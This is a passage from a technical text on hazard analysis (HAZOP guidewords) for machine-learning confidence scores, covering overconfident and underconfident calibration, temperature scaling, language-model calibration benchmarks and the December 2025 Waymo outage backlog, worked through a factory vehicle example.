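| Early | The gate uses a score before the model or the map is ready | Late: waiting would make an Early score more reliable and a Late one less so |
| Part of | The score lacks something the intent requires, such as its stretch number | No: with Part of, a number arrives |
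| As well as | A second number arrives that the gate could mistake for the score | Other than: with As well as, the correct score arrives too |
| Other than | A number for something else takes the place of the score | More: the number would be correct for another stretch, answer or quantity |
| Intermittent | The score changes or disappears from picture to picture while the scene stays the same | No: only a series of pictures can reveal Intermittent |

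More and Less describe groups of answers. A team can check a single distance reading because a distance has a true value in every picture, but it can check a score only against many outcomes. The design intent allows up to 225 wrong answers in 15,000, so one wrong answer with a score of 0.99 is not a deviation, and More applies only from the 226th wrong answer.

The team should also apply More and Less within subgroups. In the aisle with glass doors, answers with a score of 0.99 are right 93% of the time. The score is too high there, so More applies to that aisle even though the group as a whole is calibrated. A separate calibration map for the aisle would correct this.

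Reverse needs a new meaning because Molloy and McDermid use it for a change of sign, as when a pedestrian seems to be walking towards the vehicle instead of away. Probabilities have no sign, but they can be in the wrong order. The table's definition covers partial errors in the order as well as a complete inversion, because an order that is wrong only among the highest scores can still make the gate ineffective.

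"Early" applies when a gate reads the link too soon and may get a raw output that the calibration map hasn't yet processed, even though a quick score leaves more time to brake. It also applies on a longer timescale, when an engineer puts a map into service after fitting it on a few hundred answers.

The guideword "as well as" would apply if the link carried both the raw output and the calibrated score. The vehicle might work for months until a software update swapped the two fields and the gate read 0.995 instead of 0.90.

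"Intermittent" matters because one high score is enough for the gate to let the vehicle through. Suppose a pallet blocks the stretch, and the model answers "clear" with a score above the threshold on 5% of pictures. If the vehicle takes a new picture whenever it stops, and the mistakes are independent, the probability of a wrong go within ten pictures is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. Checking only the first picture would usually miss the problem, because the vehicle stops on that picture 95% of the time.

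The list leaves out Before and After because each score carries the number of its stretch, which lets the gate match scores to stretches whatever order they arrive in. A missing number is classed as Part of, and a wrong number as Other than.

### Faults that fit two guidewords

Even with these tests, one fault can appear under several words. *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016) describes a method that applies guidewords to diagrams in UML, a standard notation for describing software and its use. One system that Guiochet and his colleagues studied was a robotic walking frame that helps patients stand up, walk and sit down. The hazard that the robot might unbalance a patient and cause a fall came up 98 times across the three kinds of diagram.

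Guiochet writes that this redundancy is "not an issue", because the aim is to list hazards and it doesn't matter which word led to each one. This is reasonable for a list, but if the team adds up how often something goes wrong, an event that appears in two rows will be counted twice. The team must add up these frequencies if it wants to estimate risk as Chambers does in a later table of protection layers.

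A team can avoid this by choosing the guideword based on what the gate receives and recording any earlier fault as a cause. One row holds the cause, consequences and action, and other guidewords that lead to the same fault get a reference to it. The distinction is necessary because a fault can change form on its way to the node, as in Pumfrey's example of missing sensor readings that turn into an out-of-date value.

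Drift that causes overconfidence is a common case. Suppose the factory polishes its floor, and the reflections reduce the accuracy of answers scored 0.99 to 97%. The calibration map dates from before the polishing, which suggests Late. But the gate receives scores that are too high, so the full row goes under More, with the old map as its cause. If the polished floor also makes the scores in another group too low, the team writes a second full row under Less, because those scores cause needless stops.

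A score stuck at 1.0 could be classed as No or More. Suppose the calibration map fails and sends nothing, and a program fills in 1.0 in its place. No real score exists, but the gate still receives a number above the threshold, so it lets the vehicle proceed on all 100,000 "clear" answers, including the 1,030 wrong ones. This is More, and the failed map is its cause. The design intent allows only four values, none of which is 1.0, so a gate that accepted only those values would stop the vehicle instead. That check belongs in the safeguards column.

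The two faults then take up four rows, and only two of those rows have consequences. The last column gives the extra wrong goes per 100,000 "clear" answers.

| Row | Guideword | What the gate receives | Cause | Extra wrong goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | More | 0.99 on answers that are right 97% of the time | The map is older than the polished floor | 300 |
| 2 | Late | See row 1 | | |
| 3 | More | 1.0 on every "clear" answer | The map sends nothing and a program fills in 1.0 | 800 |
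| 4 | No | See row 3 | | |

A score stuck at 0.9897, the overall share of right answers, is harder to match to a guideword. It is calibrated, and no wrong answer scores above a right one because all the answers tie, but the gate would pass every answer. The team should record it under Part of, because the score has the calibration that the intent requires but doesn't rank the answers.

### Challenging the design intent

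A more basic objection to guidewords is that they only find departures from the intent. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) describes HAZOP as based on the assumption that deviations from design or operating intentions cause risk events, and Qi and colleagues describe it similarly. If the intent is unsafe, a system can do harm without deviating from it.

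*Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) shows how this happens with learned models. It classifies hazardous outputs by whether the developers expected that kind of behaviour and whether the output is accurate, giving four "hazard contribution modes". An accurate output can be hazardous whether or not anyone expected it. In one example, a car's perception system still detects some lane markings that a road crew has removed. It measures the distance to the old markings correctly, and the car drifts out of its lane. In another, an aircraft has learned to avoid collisions by banking left, which is a good choice in many situations. But when it meets another aircraft head-on, the rules of the air require both to bank right, so banking left could be catastrophic.

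The same can happen with a confidence score. Suppose somebody leaves a floor hatch open in a factory aisle. The vehicle's design intent defines the event as the stretch holding no object taller than 5 centimetres, and a hole is not an object. The model outputs "clear" with a score of 0.999. The answer is right by that definition, but the vehicle drives into the hole. The score meets every line of its intent, so none of the ten guidewords would produce a row for this accident.

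A study of the whole vehicle should catch the problem, because the vehicle has plainly departed from its intent, which was to get to the next stretch undamaged. But the people studying the score can't be sure that anyone has done such a study, or that it considered open hatches. They should therefore challenge the score's intent themselves before they use the first guideword. For each line of the intent, they suppose that the score meets it exactly and ask what could still go wrong.

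The line for the event would prompt the team to ask about holes, spilled oil and loads hanging above the floor. The line for the conditions would prompt it to ask what happens if someone walks into a closed aisle. If the team finds a problem, it fills in a worksheet row as usual, with "Intent" in the guideword column. For the hatch, the action would be to include holes in the definition of the event. The engineers would then have to mark the past answers again and refit the calibration map.

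More seriously, the line for the gate shows that it passes 230 wrong answers out of 100,000 even when the scores are perfectly calibrated. The gate lets the vehicle into 95,000 stretches of 3 metres, which take about 40 hours to cross at 2 metres per second. The design intent therefore allows almost six wrong "go" decisions per hour of driving. The threshold is still the best one for this model and these costs, but many factory owners would refuse to run such a vehicle. The team might recommend a second sensor before considering any deviations.

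This step is less systematic than the rest of the study because it depends on somebody thinking of a case such as an open hatch. Molloy and McDermid note that methods focused on failures do not explicitly assess whether the intended function is safe. They point to newer standards for the "safety of the intended function", but doubt whether these can cope with increasingly complex systems. Smith and colleagues offer their modes as a guide to thinking about hazards and don't claim that the modes are complete.

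### Guidewords that find nothing

No list of guidewords has been proved complete. Guiochet considers a formal proof impossible and relies on experience with three robots. For the walking frame, a safety analyst and robotics experts discussed the design in a workshop and identified six hazards in a preliminary hazard analysis. HAZOP-UML found the same six and ten more. This is encouraging, but the laboratory that invented the method also trained the people who used it, and they may have found some of the additional hazards simply because they spent longer looking. The comparison also can't reveal hazards that both methods missed.

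The results do support keeping guidewords that rarely produce anything. One of the ten additional hazards, that the robot might get in the way of medical staff during an emergency, came up only once, compared with 98 times for the risk of a fall.

Guiochet also counted how often each guideword was useful for a mobile factory robot with an arm. When the analyst applied "No" to the order of messages between the robot and its user, 75 of 91 deviations made sense. For "More than", meaning that a message comes too often, 7 of 91 did. "Less than", meaning that a message comes too rarely, produced none because the diagrams didn't specify how often any message should come. Guiochet kept the guideword for systems whose diagrams do.

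When a team finds no deviation for a guideword, the design intent may therefore be incomplete. If the vehicle's design intent set no time limit for the score to arrive, a score that took three seconds would break no requirement, and a team could go through Late without finding a deviation. Before leaving a worksheet row empty, the team should check that the intent includes a requirement to which that guideword applies.

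## Overconfident scores (guideword More)

More is the deviation in which the gate receives scores that are too high. It occurs at a score $s$ when

$$P(\text{right} \mid S = s) < s,$$

so that among answers with a score of $s$, fewer than a share $s$ are right. The design intent sets how large the gap may be. For the vehicle, at least 98.5% of answers with a score of 0.99 have to be right.

### Overconfidence on average, at the threshold and in a subgroup

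The quickest check is to compare the average score with the accuracy. If the average score is higher, the model is overconfident on average. But errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose 4,000 answers have a score of 0.99 but only 90% are right, while another 1,000 have a score of 0.60 and 96% are right. The first group contains 360 more mistakes than its scores imply and the second contains 360 fewer, so the average score equals the accuracy. The gate still wrongly passes the first group and wrongly stops the vehicle for the second.

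Overconfidence changes the gate's decision only when the score is above the threshold and the true share of right answers is below it. So a team needs to count the right and wrong answers at each score the gate lets through.

Even that count can miss overconfidence in a subgroup. In the aisle with glass doors, for example, only 93% of the answers scored 0.99 are right. To detect this, the team has to record the aisle along with the score and the outcome.

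### Training that keeps raising scores

One cause is the usual way of training a classifier. Engineers adjust the model to reduce its negative log-likelihood, the sum of $-\ln p$ over the training pictures, where $p$ is the score the model gives the right answer. A right answer with a score of 0.99 adds 0.010 to the total, and one with a score of 0.999 adds 0.001. Once the model gets nearly every training picture right, training can still reduce the total by pushing the scores towards 1.

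The model still makes mistakes on new pictures, so the higher scores do harm there. A wrong answer adds 4.6 to the loss if its score was 0.99 and 6.9 if it was 0.999. If one answer in a hundred is wrong, the average loss is 0.056 when every score is 0.99 and 0.070 when every score is 0.999. The model makes almost no mistakes on the training pictures, so training on them does little to keep its scores from rising past 0.99.

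*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reports this in a 110-layer network that sorted small pictures into 100 categories. Late in training, further training cut the network's error on new pictures from 29% to 27% but made its probabilities for them less reliable, as measured by negative log-likelihood.

The result surprised Guo and colleagues, because a 2005 study had found that neural networks were usually well calibrated on tasks with two possible answers. Most of the newer networks they tested had an ECE between 4% and 10%. A 110-layer network reached 16.5% on the 100-category pictures, compared with 4.9% for an old five-layer design. Deeper and wider networks had a higher ECE, and so did networks trained with less weight decay, a penalty that keeps a model's internal numbers small. Guo and colleagues do not claim to have proved that these choices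 cause overconfidence. However, calibration kept improving as they increased the penalty beyond the level that gave the best accuracy, so a team that chooses its settings by accuracy alone may end up with scores that are less well calibrated than they could have been.

### Calibration data easier than the field

A calibration map can correct the effects of training, but only if the engineers fit it on data like those the model will receive in use. Suppose they photograph whole pallets in the middle of well-lit aisles. Among 1,000 "clear" answers with a certain raw output, 10 are wrong, so the map gives that output a score of 0.99. In the factory, many pallets are half hidden behind a rack, and 100 of 1,000 "clear" answers with the same raw output are wrong. The map still gives a score of 0.99, which is accurate for the engineers' photographs but too high for the factory, where the score should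 be 0.90.

Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, warn of the same problem in test sets for cars. If most of the objects in a test set are large and unobstructed, the average result will be a poor guide to performance on the road. They also describe leakage, in which nearly identical pictures from one video sequence end up in both the training and evaluation data. This could easily happen in the factory, because a pallet that stays in place for a week appears in hundreds of similar pictures. If the engineers divide these at random, the model will in effect have been trained on many of the calibration pictures, so it will do better on them than on new ones. Dividing the pictures by week or by aisle makes this less likely.

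### Unfamiliar inputs

The input may also contain something that was in neither the training data nor the calibration data, and softmax will still produce a normal-looking score. For example, the floor is visible through a clean pane of glass, so the model may produce almost the same raw output as for an empty aisle. Abrecht and colleagues conclude that softmax values cannot be read as the probability of being right, because softmax covers only a fixed set of possible answers and the world contains things outside that set. Molloy and McDermid note that learned models are often overconfident on inputs that were rare in training. Someone could also exploit this weakness, for instance by putting a printed pattern on an obstacle.

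Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, measured how calibration changes as inputs become less familiar. They trained image classifiers on ordinary pictures and tested them on 80 distorted versions of the test set, covering 16 kinds of distortion at five strengths. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortion increased. For CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, the median ECE over the distorted versions was 0.127, and in the worst quarter it was at least 0.288. In another test, models trained on handwritten digits with most of the methods gave high scores to pictures that had no right answer.

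These experiments used older networks, so their figures are weak evidence of how overconfident a current camera model will be. The mechanism doesn't depend on the network's age, though. A team can easily repeat the test by blurring or darkening its own pictures and counting the wrong answers at each score.

### Language models and rewards

After a language model learns to continue text, developers train it further with rewards, which may come from automatic grading or from people who compare its replies. Suppose a grader gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average by answering and nothing by declining, so it maximises its reward by always answering. *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) lists rewards of this kind among the reasons language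 models are often overconfident. Tests can also reward guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks on which a wrong solution and an admission of uncertainty both score zero.

Such a grader also ignores any percentage the model gives with its answer, so the reward does not keep the percentage accurate. Human preferences could make it less accurate, because people who cannot check two replies may prefer the one that sounds more certain. Training on their choices would then favour high percentages for both right and wrong answers.

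Developers can instead train a model to predict its own accuracy. Yax and colleagues did this with ten open-weight models, using factual multiple-choice questions. On questions close to the training data, the models' confidence followed their actual accuracy. In other subjects, it followed the consistency of their answers, meaning how strongly a model favoured one option over the others. A model that consistently makes the same mistake would be confident in it. Agreement is good evidence only when mistakes vary, so the ten camera models that all miss the same pane of glass have this problem too.

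### The figures from Humanity's Last Exam

Much of the recent evidence on language models comes from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult questions from many academic fields. As *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) describes, each model gives an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. The benchmark reports a root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error:

$$\text{RMS error} = \sqrt{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,(\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b)^2}$$

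The symbols mean the same as in the ECE, but squaring the gaps gives more weight to large ones. For the same groups of answers, this error is at least as large as the ECE, so the two values aren't directly comparable.

When *Humanity's Last Exam* launched in early 2025, models had calibration errors above 80% and accuracies below 10%, according to Scale Labs' leaderboard. Calibration errors that large must come from overconfidence, because a model that is almost always wrong has very little room to be underconfident. In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, Han (2025) found significantly lower calibration errors for these two later models than for their predecessors.

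On the leaderboard as updated in September 2026, the most accurate entry answers 54.80% of the questions correctly and has a calibration error of 39%. The next two have almost the same accuracy, 46.50% and 46.44%, but calibration errors of 20% and 51%. The one with the 51% error is Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro has an accuracy of 44.32% and a calibration error of 38%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 has an accuracy of 36.20% and a calibration error of 47%. Accuracy is a poor guide to how far one can trust a model's stated confidence.

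There are two reasons not to apply these figures to language models in general. First, contributors could submit a question only if several leading models failed to answer it correctly, so the benchmark consists of questions that models tend to get wrong. A model could be calibrated over all the questions people ask and still be overconfident on this selection. Second, some of the benchmark's answers were wrong. When *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected faulty questions, the calibration error of Gemini 3 Pro fell from 56% to 49% on the full set, and from 74% to 45% on the questions that had needed revision. An engineer who finds a score too high should therefore check a sample of the outcome labels before attributing the error to the model.

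The size of a calibration error also doesn't show its direction, so a team needs to know whether confidence is above or below accuracy to choose the guideword. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out that a model that was always right and always stated 0% confidence would have a calibration error of 100%, which would be a case of Less.

*Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026) tested models on a more ordinary task, judging from police reports whether road crashes had particular features, and compared 2,465 of these judgements with human labels. One leading language model and a specialised model gave probabilities that were too high. Another leading language model had a calibration error of only 0.0027, about a tenth that of either other model. People can be well calibrated too. In *GRACE* (2025), a test in which clues to each question appear one at a time, the top human teams were more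 accurate and better calibrated than the models of the time.

### The vehicle with overconfident scores

Suppose the factory's engineers refit the calibration map on the easy pictures of whole pallets. The new map gives a score of 0.99 to the 4,000 answers that used to receive 0.90. The model hasn't changed, and 400 of those answers are still wrong.

| Per 100,000 "clear" answers | Calibrated scores | Overconfident scores |
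|---|---|---|
| Answers the gate passes | 95,000 | 99,000 |
| Wrong goes | 230 | 630 |
| Needless stops | 4,200 | 600 |
| Stops that prevent a wrong go | 800 | 400 |
| Total cost, in needless stops | 15,700 | 32,100 |
| Accuracy | 98.97% | 98.97% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.36% |
| AUROC | 0.926 | 0.8995 |

The number of wrong goes almost triples, from about 6 to about 15 per hour of driving at 2 metres per second, and the total cost doubles. An accuracy test cannot detect this, however many pictures it uses, because it only compares answers with outcomes, and both are the same as before. The vehicle also stops 1,000 times instead of 5,000, so a manager who tracks deliveries but not collisions would think the new map was an improvement.

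The ECE of 0.36% is less impressive than it looks, because overconfidence alone could not have pushed it above 1.03%, the share of wrong answers. No score can exceed 1, so even a map that gave every answer a score of 1.0 would have an ECE of only 1.03%. Guo and colleagues noticed something similar on two of their data sets. The ECE was below 1%, but the networks also made very few mistakes, and the ratio of ECE to error was much like that on the other data sets.

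AUROC falls because the map merges two groups with different accuracies. The result is just below the 0.90 that the design intent requires, a shortfall so small that random variation could easily hide it in a smaller sample.

The calibration line of the design intent gives a much clearer warning. Of the 19,000 answers that now score 0.99, the intent allows 285 to be wrong, but 550 are. The team could detect this by checking 1,000 of these answers at random. It would expect about 10 mistakes from a calibrated score and would find about 29, far more than chance would explain. It could also notice, without checking any outcomes, that the score 0.90 had disappeared from the vehicle's logs.

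### Temperature scaling

The best-known repair for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw numbers by a constant $T$, the temperature, before the softmax step. With two possible answers, this amounts to working with the logit of the score,

$$z = \ln\frac{s}{1-s},$$

and calculating a new score from it:

$$s' = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z/T}}$$

A score of 0.99 has a logit of $\ln 99$, or 4.60. Dividing by a temperature of 2.09 gives 2.20, which is the logit of 0.90. Temperatures above 1 move every score towards 0.5, and temperatures below 1 move scores away from it. Dividing by the temperature never changes which of the two answers scores higher, so the accuracy stays the same.

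Engineers choose $T$ by trying values on held-out data, which they did not use for training, and keeping the one with the lowest negative log-likelihood. Minimizing this same quantity in training made the scores overconfident. On held-out data, however, the model makes its usual share of mistakes, and each mistake with a high score greatly increases the negative log-likelihood, so the best $T$ lowers the scores.

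Guo and colleagues found that this reduced the ECE of their 110-layer network on the 100-category pictures from 16.53% to 1.26%. On the task of judging whether film reviews were positive or negative, it reduced the ECE from 6.63% to 1.84%. A more flexible method, which fitted about 10,000 numbers for the 100 categories, raised the first network's ECE to 25.49% because it fitted chance patterns in a small held-out set, which is hard to do with a single number.

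*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes temperature scaling for two answers as a special case of Platt scaling, which also adds a constant to the logit. The constant helps when a model is biased towards one answer. If the vehicle's scores are too high for "clear" and too low for "blocked", temperature scaling will move both towards 0.5 and make the error for "blocked" worse, whereas Platt scaling can move both in the right direction.

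### Where one temperature fails

With the overconfident map, the gate receives a score of 0.99 for 19,000 answers, which is too high for 4,000 of them. A temperature of 2.09 would correct those 4,000 scores, but it would also lower the other 15,000 to 0.90 and the scores of the 80,000 answers at 0.999 to 0.965. Every score would then be below the threshold, so the vehicle would never move.

Fitting $T$ in the usual way avoids this but leaves all the gate's decisions unchanged, including the 630 wrong goes. Most of the answers are already calibrated, so the temperature with the lowest negative log-likelihood over the whole record is only about 1.16. It reduces 0.99 to 0.981, which is still just above the threshold of 50/51.

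In this case, a better repair is to refit the map on pictures from the working factory. The two groups still have different raw outputs, so a map that assigns a separate score to each range of raw outputs can restore 0.90 and 0.99.

Scores in the aisle with glass doors are harder to correct, because answers there have the same raw output as other answers that are right more often. The engineers could fit a separate temperature for that aisle if the map took the vehicle's aisle as an input. A temperature of 1.78 would reduce 0.99 to 0.93 there, but it would also reduce 0.999 to just below the threshold, even if the answers scored 0.999 were already calibrated. Giving the aisle its own map, with a value for each group, would avoid that.

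Distribution shift causes a different failure. $T$ is a constant, so it stays the same when the model becomes less accurate. If it turns a score of 0.99 into 0.90 because 90% of those answers were right on a dry floor, it will do the same on a wet floor where only 80% are right. A correction can also become outdated as the factory changes.

Ovadia and colleagues tested temperature scaling on shifted data and compared it with an ensemble, which averages the scores of ten separately trained networks. The table gives the median ECE over the shifted versions of each data set. ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 categories, and Criteo contains records from online advertising.

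| Data | No correction | Temperature scaling | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.037 |
| ImageNet | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.032 |
| Criteo | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.100 |

Temperature scaling helped with the distorted pictures, though less than the ensemble did, and its ECE rose considerably as the distortion got stronger. An ensemble has an advantage on unfamiliar pictures because its networks may give different answers, which lowers the average score. Five networks gave most of the benefit of a larger ensemble, but the vehicle would still need the computing power to run all five within its 0.5-second limit. On the advertising records, temperature scaling was slightly worse than no correction and ensembles did little, so a team should test any repair under the shifts it expects at its own site.

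### Raising the threshold instead

A team might prefer to leave the scores alone and raise the gate's threshold. With a single gate and two possible answers, this can have exactly the same effect as temperature scaling. Dividing the logit by 2.09 and comparing the resulting score with a threshold of 0.980 gives the same decisions as comparing the original score with a threshold of 0.9997.

A corrected score is still meant to be a probability, so the formula $L/(L+c)$ continues to give the right threshold if the cost of a collision changes. Other users of the score, such as a sensor-fusion program or a human operator, can rely on the same number. If the engineers raise the threshold instead, the score remains wrong for those other users, and the engineers have to find a new threshold by trial whenever the costs change.

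Like a single temperature, raising the threshold cannot separate answers that have the same score. The next table compares the repairs for the overconfident map.

| Repair | Wrong goes | Needless stops | Total cost, in needless stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 630 | 600 | 32,100 |
| $T$ = 1.16, fitted on the whole record | 630 | 600 | 32,100 |
| $T$ = 2.09 for every answer | 0 | 98,970 | 98,970 |
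| Threshold raised to 0.995 | 80 | 19,050 | 23,050 |
| Map refitted on factory pictures | 230 | 4,200 | 15,700 |

The higher threshold eliminates more wrong goes than the refitted map, but it causes over four times as many needless stops. Raising the threshold is still a sensible first step when somebody discovers the fault, because engineers can do it in minutes. Refitting the map requires collecting new pictures and marking the answers as right or wrong.

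## Underconfident scores (guideword Less)

Less is the deviation in which the gate receives scores that are too low. It occurs at a score $s$ when

$$P(\text{right} \mid S = s) > s,$$

so that among answers with a score of $s$, more than a share $s$ are right. Teams tend to let this deviation pass because its immediate effect is that the vehicle stops, and a stationary vehicle looks safe. Some researchers take a similar view. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that three newer image models were underconfident on ordinary test pictures, and suggested that this "may offer advantages in safety-critical domains" such as medicine.

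Their results offer some support for this. Distribution shift usually lowers accuracy more than it lowers confidence, so a model that starts out underconfident has some room before it becomes overconfident. On a second set of real photographs, the newer models' ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while the older models' ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051. But nobody chose the size of this margin to suit a particular use, whereas the gate's threshold is 0.980 because a wrong go is as bad as 50 needless stops. Lowering the scores for safety as well would count the harm of a collision twice.

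### Cures for overconfidence that go too far

Several causes of low scores began as remedies for high ones. One is label smoothing, which lowers the training target for the right answer from 1 to $1-\varepsilon$ and divides the remaining $\varepsilon$ among the other answers. *On Mixup Training* (2019) reports that values of $\varepsilon$ between 0.05 and 0.1 worked best in its tests. With two possible answers and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the target for the right answer is 0.95. If 99% of a group of similar pictures show a clear path, the score that minimises the training loss is 0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.941. The loss-minimising score can't exceed 0.95 for any group, so a vehicle that used these scores without a calibration map would hardly ever move.

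Mixup blends pairs of training pictures and their labels in the same proportions. A blend of 70% empty aisle and 30% pallet has a target of 0.70 for "clear". The camera never takes such pictures, but a network trained on them tends to give middling scores to real pictures too. Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, found that networks trained with mixup are typically underconfident.

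Averaging over several models also lowers scores. Suppose two calibrated models rely on independent evidence, the path is clear half the time, and both give "clear" a score of 0.90. Each contributes odds of 9 to 1, so the true odds are 81 to 1, a probability of 0.988. The average is still 0.90, so the gate stops the vehicle. Rahaman and Thiery prove that, with two possible answers, the average of calibrated models is underconfident overall unless the models are identical, and that the effect grows as the models disagree more. *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (2021) reaches the same conclusion through theory and experiment.

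Ensembles did well in the tests by Ovadia and colleagues because the individual networks were overconfident. Averaging networks that are already underconfident worsens calibration. In one of Rahaman and Thiery's tests with mixup, single networks had an average ECE of 4.92% and their ensemble had 9.05%. *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* (2020) reports the same problem with label smoothing. Averaging first and then fitting one temperature to the result corrects this. In Rahaman and Thiery's tests with little training data, this method roughly halved the ECE of ordinary ensembles.

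A temperature can be too high, perhaps because engineers fitted it on unusually difficult pictures. If the scores were already calibrated, a temperature of 1.2 would lower a score of 0.99 to below the threshold, and a temperature of 1.8 would do the same to a score of 0.999.

Separate teams can also add safety margins without knowing about each other's. Suppose each team doubles the probability of error before passing the score on. A single doubling turns 0.99 into 0.98, which no longer exceeds the threshold. After five doublings, 0.999 becomes 0.968 and the vehicle never moves, although each team could argue that its own margin is modest.

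### Underconfidence in newer models

In Hekler and colleagues' tests, the ConvNeXt model was right on 86.2% of pictures and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094. An older model was right on 81.8% and had an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016. It was less reliable under distribution shift, and on the most distorted pictures it increased another model's ECE by 0.034.

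*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a more extreme case. A small model that answers questions about pictures was right 92.2% of the time on one data set, but most of its scores were between 0.37 and 0.63. A larger model gave every answer on a different data set a score of about 0.999 and was right only 55.6% of the time, so a threshold that suited one model would be useless for the other.

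Language models can be overconfident on difficult questions and underconfident on easy ones. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models released between 2024 and 2025. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. On science trivia and reading comprehension, however, all but the smallest model were underconfident. In another task, the models estimated a person's likely age at death and the probability that the estimate was within a given margin. For a margin of one year, they stated 34.2% on average, while the true probability was 9.6%. With wider margins, they tended towards underconfidence.

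Michael and colleagues discuss an explanation that psychologists have proposed for the same pattern in people. If confidence follows difficulty only loosely, it falls too little on hard questions and rises too little on easy ones. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found that the confidence of three models responded to difficulty even less than people's does. A team should therefore fill in rows for both More and Less, even if a benchmark has shown that its model is overconfident on average.

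### The vehicle with underconfident scores

Suppose the factory's engineers refit the calibration map on pictures from a week when dust covered the lens, and then clean the lens. The new map gives 0.90 to the 15,000 answers that should score 0.99. The next table compares the result with the calibrated record and includes two ways staff might respond to the extra stops.

| Per 100,000 "clear" answers | Calibrated scores | 0.99 reported as 0.90 | Same scores, threshold cut to 0.89 | Gate bypassed |
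|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong goes | 230 | 80 | 630 | 1,030 |
| Stops | 5,000 | 20,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Needless stops | 4,200 | 19,050 | 600 | 0 |
| Total cost, in needless stops | 15,700 | 23,050 | 32,100 | 51,500 |

Underconfident scores reduce wrong goes by almost two thirds, so the belief that low scores are safe is partly right. But the vehicle now stops at one in five of the stretches that the model classifies as clear, instead of one in twenty, and the total cost rises by 47%. This trade would be worthwhile only if a wrong go were more than 99 times as bad as a needless stop. In that case the engineers should raise the threshold instead, because others can see and question that decision.

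The underconfident map's ECE is 1.35%, which is above the 1.03% ceiling because that ceiling applies only to overconfidence. The overconfident map's ECE is only 0.36%, but that map costs more, so a team that used ECE to decide which fault to repair first would choose the wrong one.

The design intent barely detects this fault. It allows up to 98% of the answers at 0.90 to be right, and the enlarged group is 97.1% right because it still includes the 4,000 less reliable answers. AUROC falls to 0.8995, as it did with the overconfident map. The clearest sign is again that a score, in this case 0.99, is missing from the log.

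Lowering the threshold to 0.89 gets the vehicle moving, but it also lets the less reliable answers through and causes 630 wrong goes, the same number as the overconfident map. The better repair is again to refit the map, this time on pictures from the clean lens.

### When stopping is dangerous or help is slow

The calculation so far treats every needless stop as equally bad. But a vehicle that stops across a fire exit, or in front of another vehicle that cannot brake in time, may cause an injury. If a needless stop in one stretch is ten times as bad as elsewhere, wrongly driving on there is only five times as bad as stopping needlessly, and the threshold falls to 5/6, or 0.833. The vehicle should then drive on at a score of 0.90.

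Low scores can also overload the fallback, which takes over when the gate refuses. Suppose a remote operator needs 20 seconds to look at a picture and release the vehicle. The stops in the calibrated record would take 28 hours of the operator's time, and those in the underconfident record would take 111. Vehicles would then wait in a queue, including those with a real obstacle ahead.

Both kinds of harm occurred in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of the city and many traffic lights went dark. The robotaxi company Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car may first ask a remote assistant to confirm that it can proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a "concentrated spike" in these requests caused a backlog.

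Waymo (2026) told the state regulator in a filing that the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above usual, and some cars waited at dark intersections for an answer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 cars operated in the affected area and logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Not all of these stops were at dark signals, and more than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself.

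*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the consequences. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire unit on its way to a working fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. The agency cautions that it often cannot tell from its records which effects came from the cars and which from the power cut.

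### Underconfidence or an undersized fallback?

Some evidence suggests that Waymo's cars asked for help too readily. In the transcript of the California Public Utilities Commission's *Prehearing Conference* (2026), Waymo's lawyer says the company designed the confirmation protocols with a bias towards asking, out of caution in its early deployment. Waymo adds in its filing that, without an expert review of each stop, nobody can be certain the help was always necessary.

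However, a car at a dark junction in heavy traffic may have good reason to be uncertain. The same protocol had worked in smaller outages, and it worked that day until the requests piled up. Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), Waymo employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide.

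The public record is better evidence that the fallback was too small than that the scores were underconfident. A high threshold or a fixed rule could cause a bias towards asking even if every score was accurate. To show underconfidence, Waymo would have to compare the scores behind the requests with how often it was safe to go. People doing a hazard study wouldn't need to settle this before acting, because the remedy in either case is more capacity or fewer requests in a power cut.

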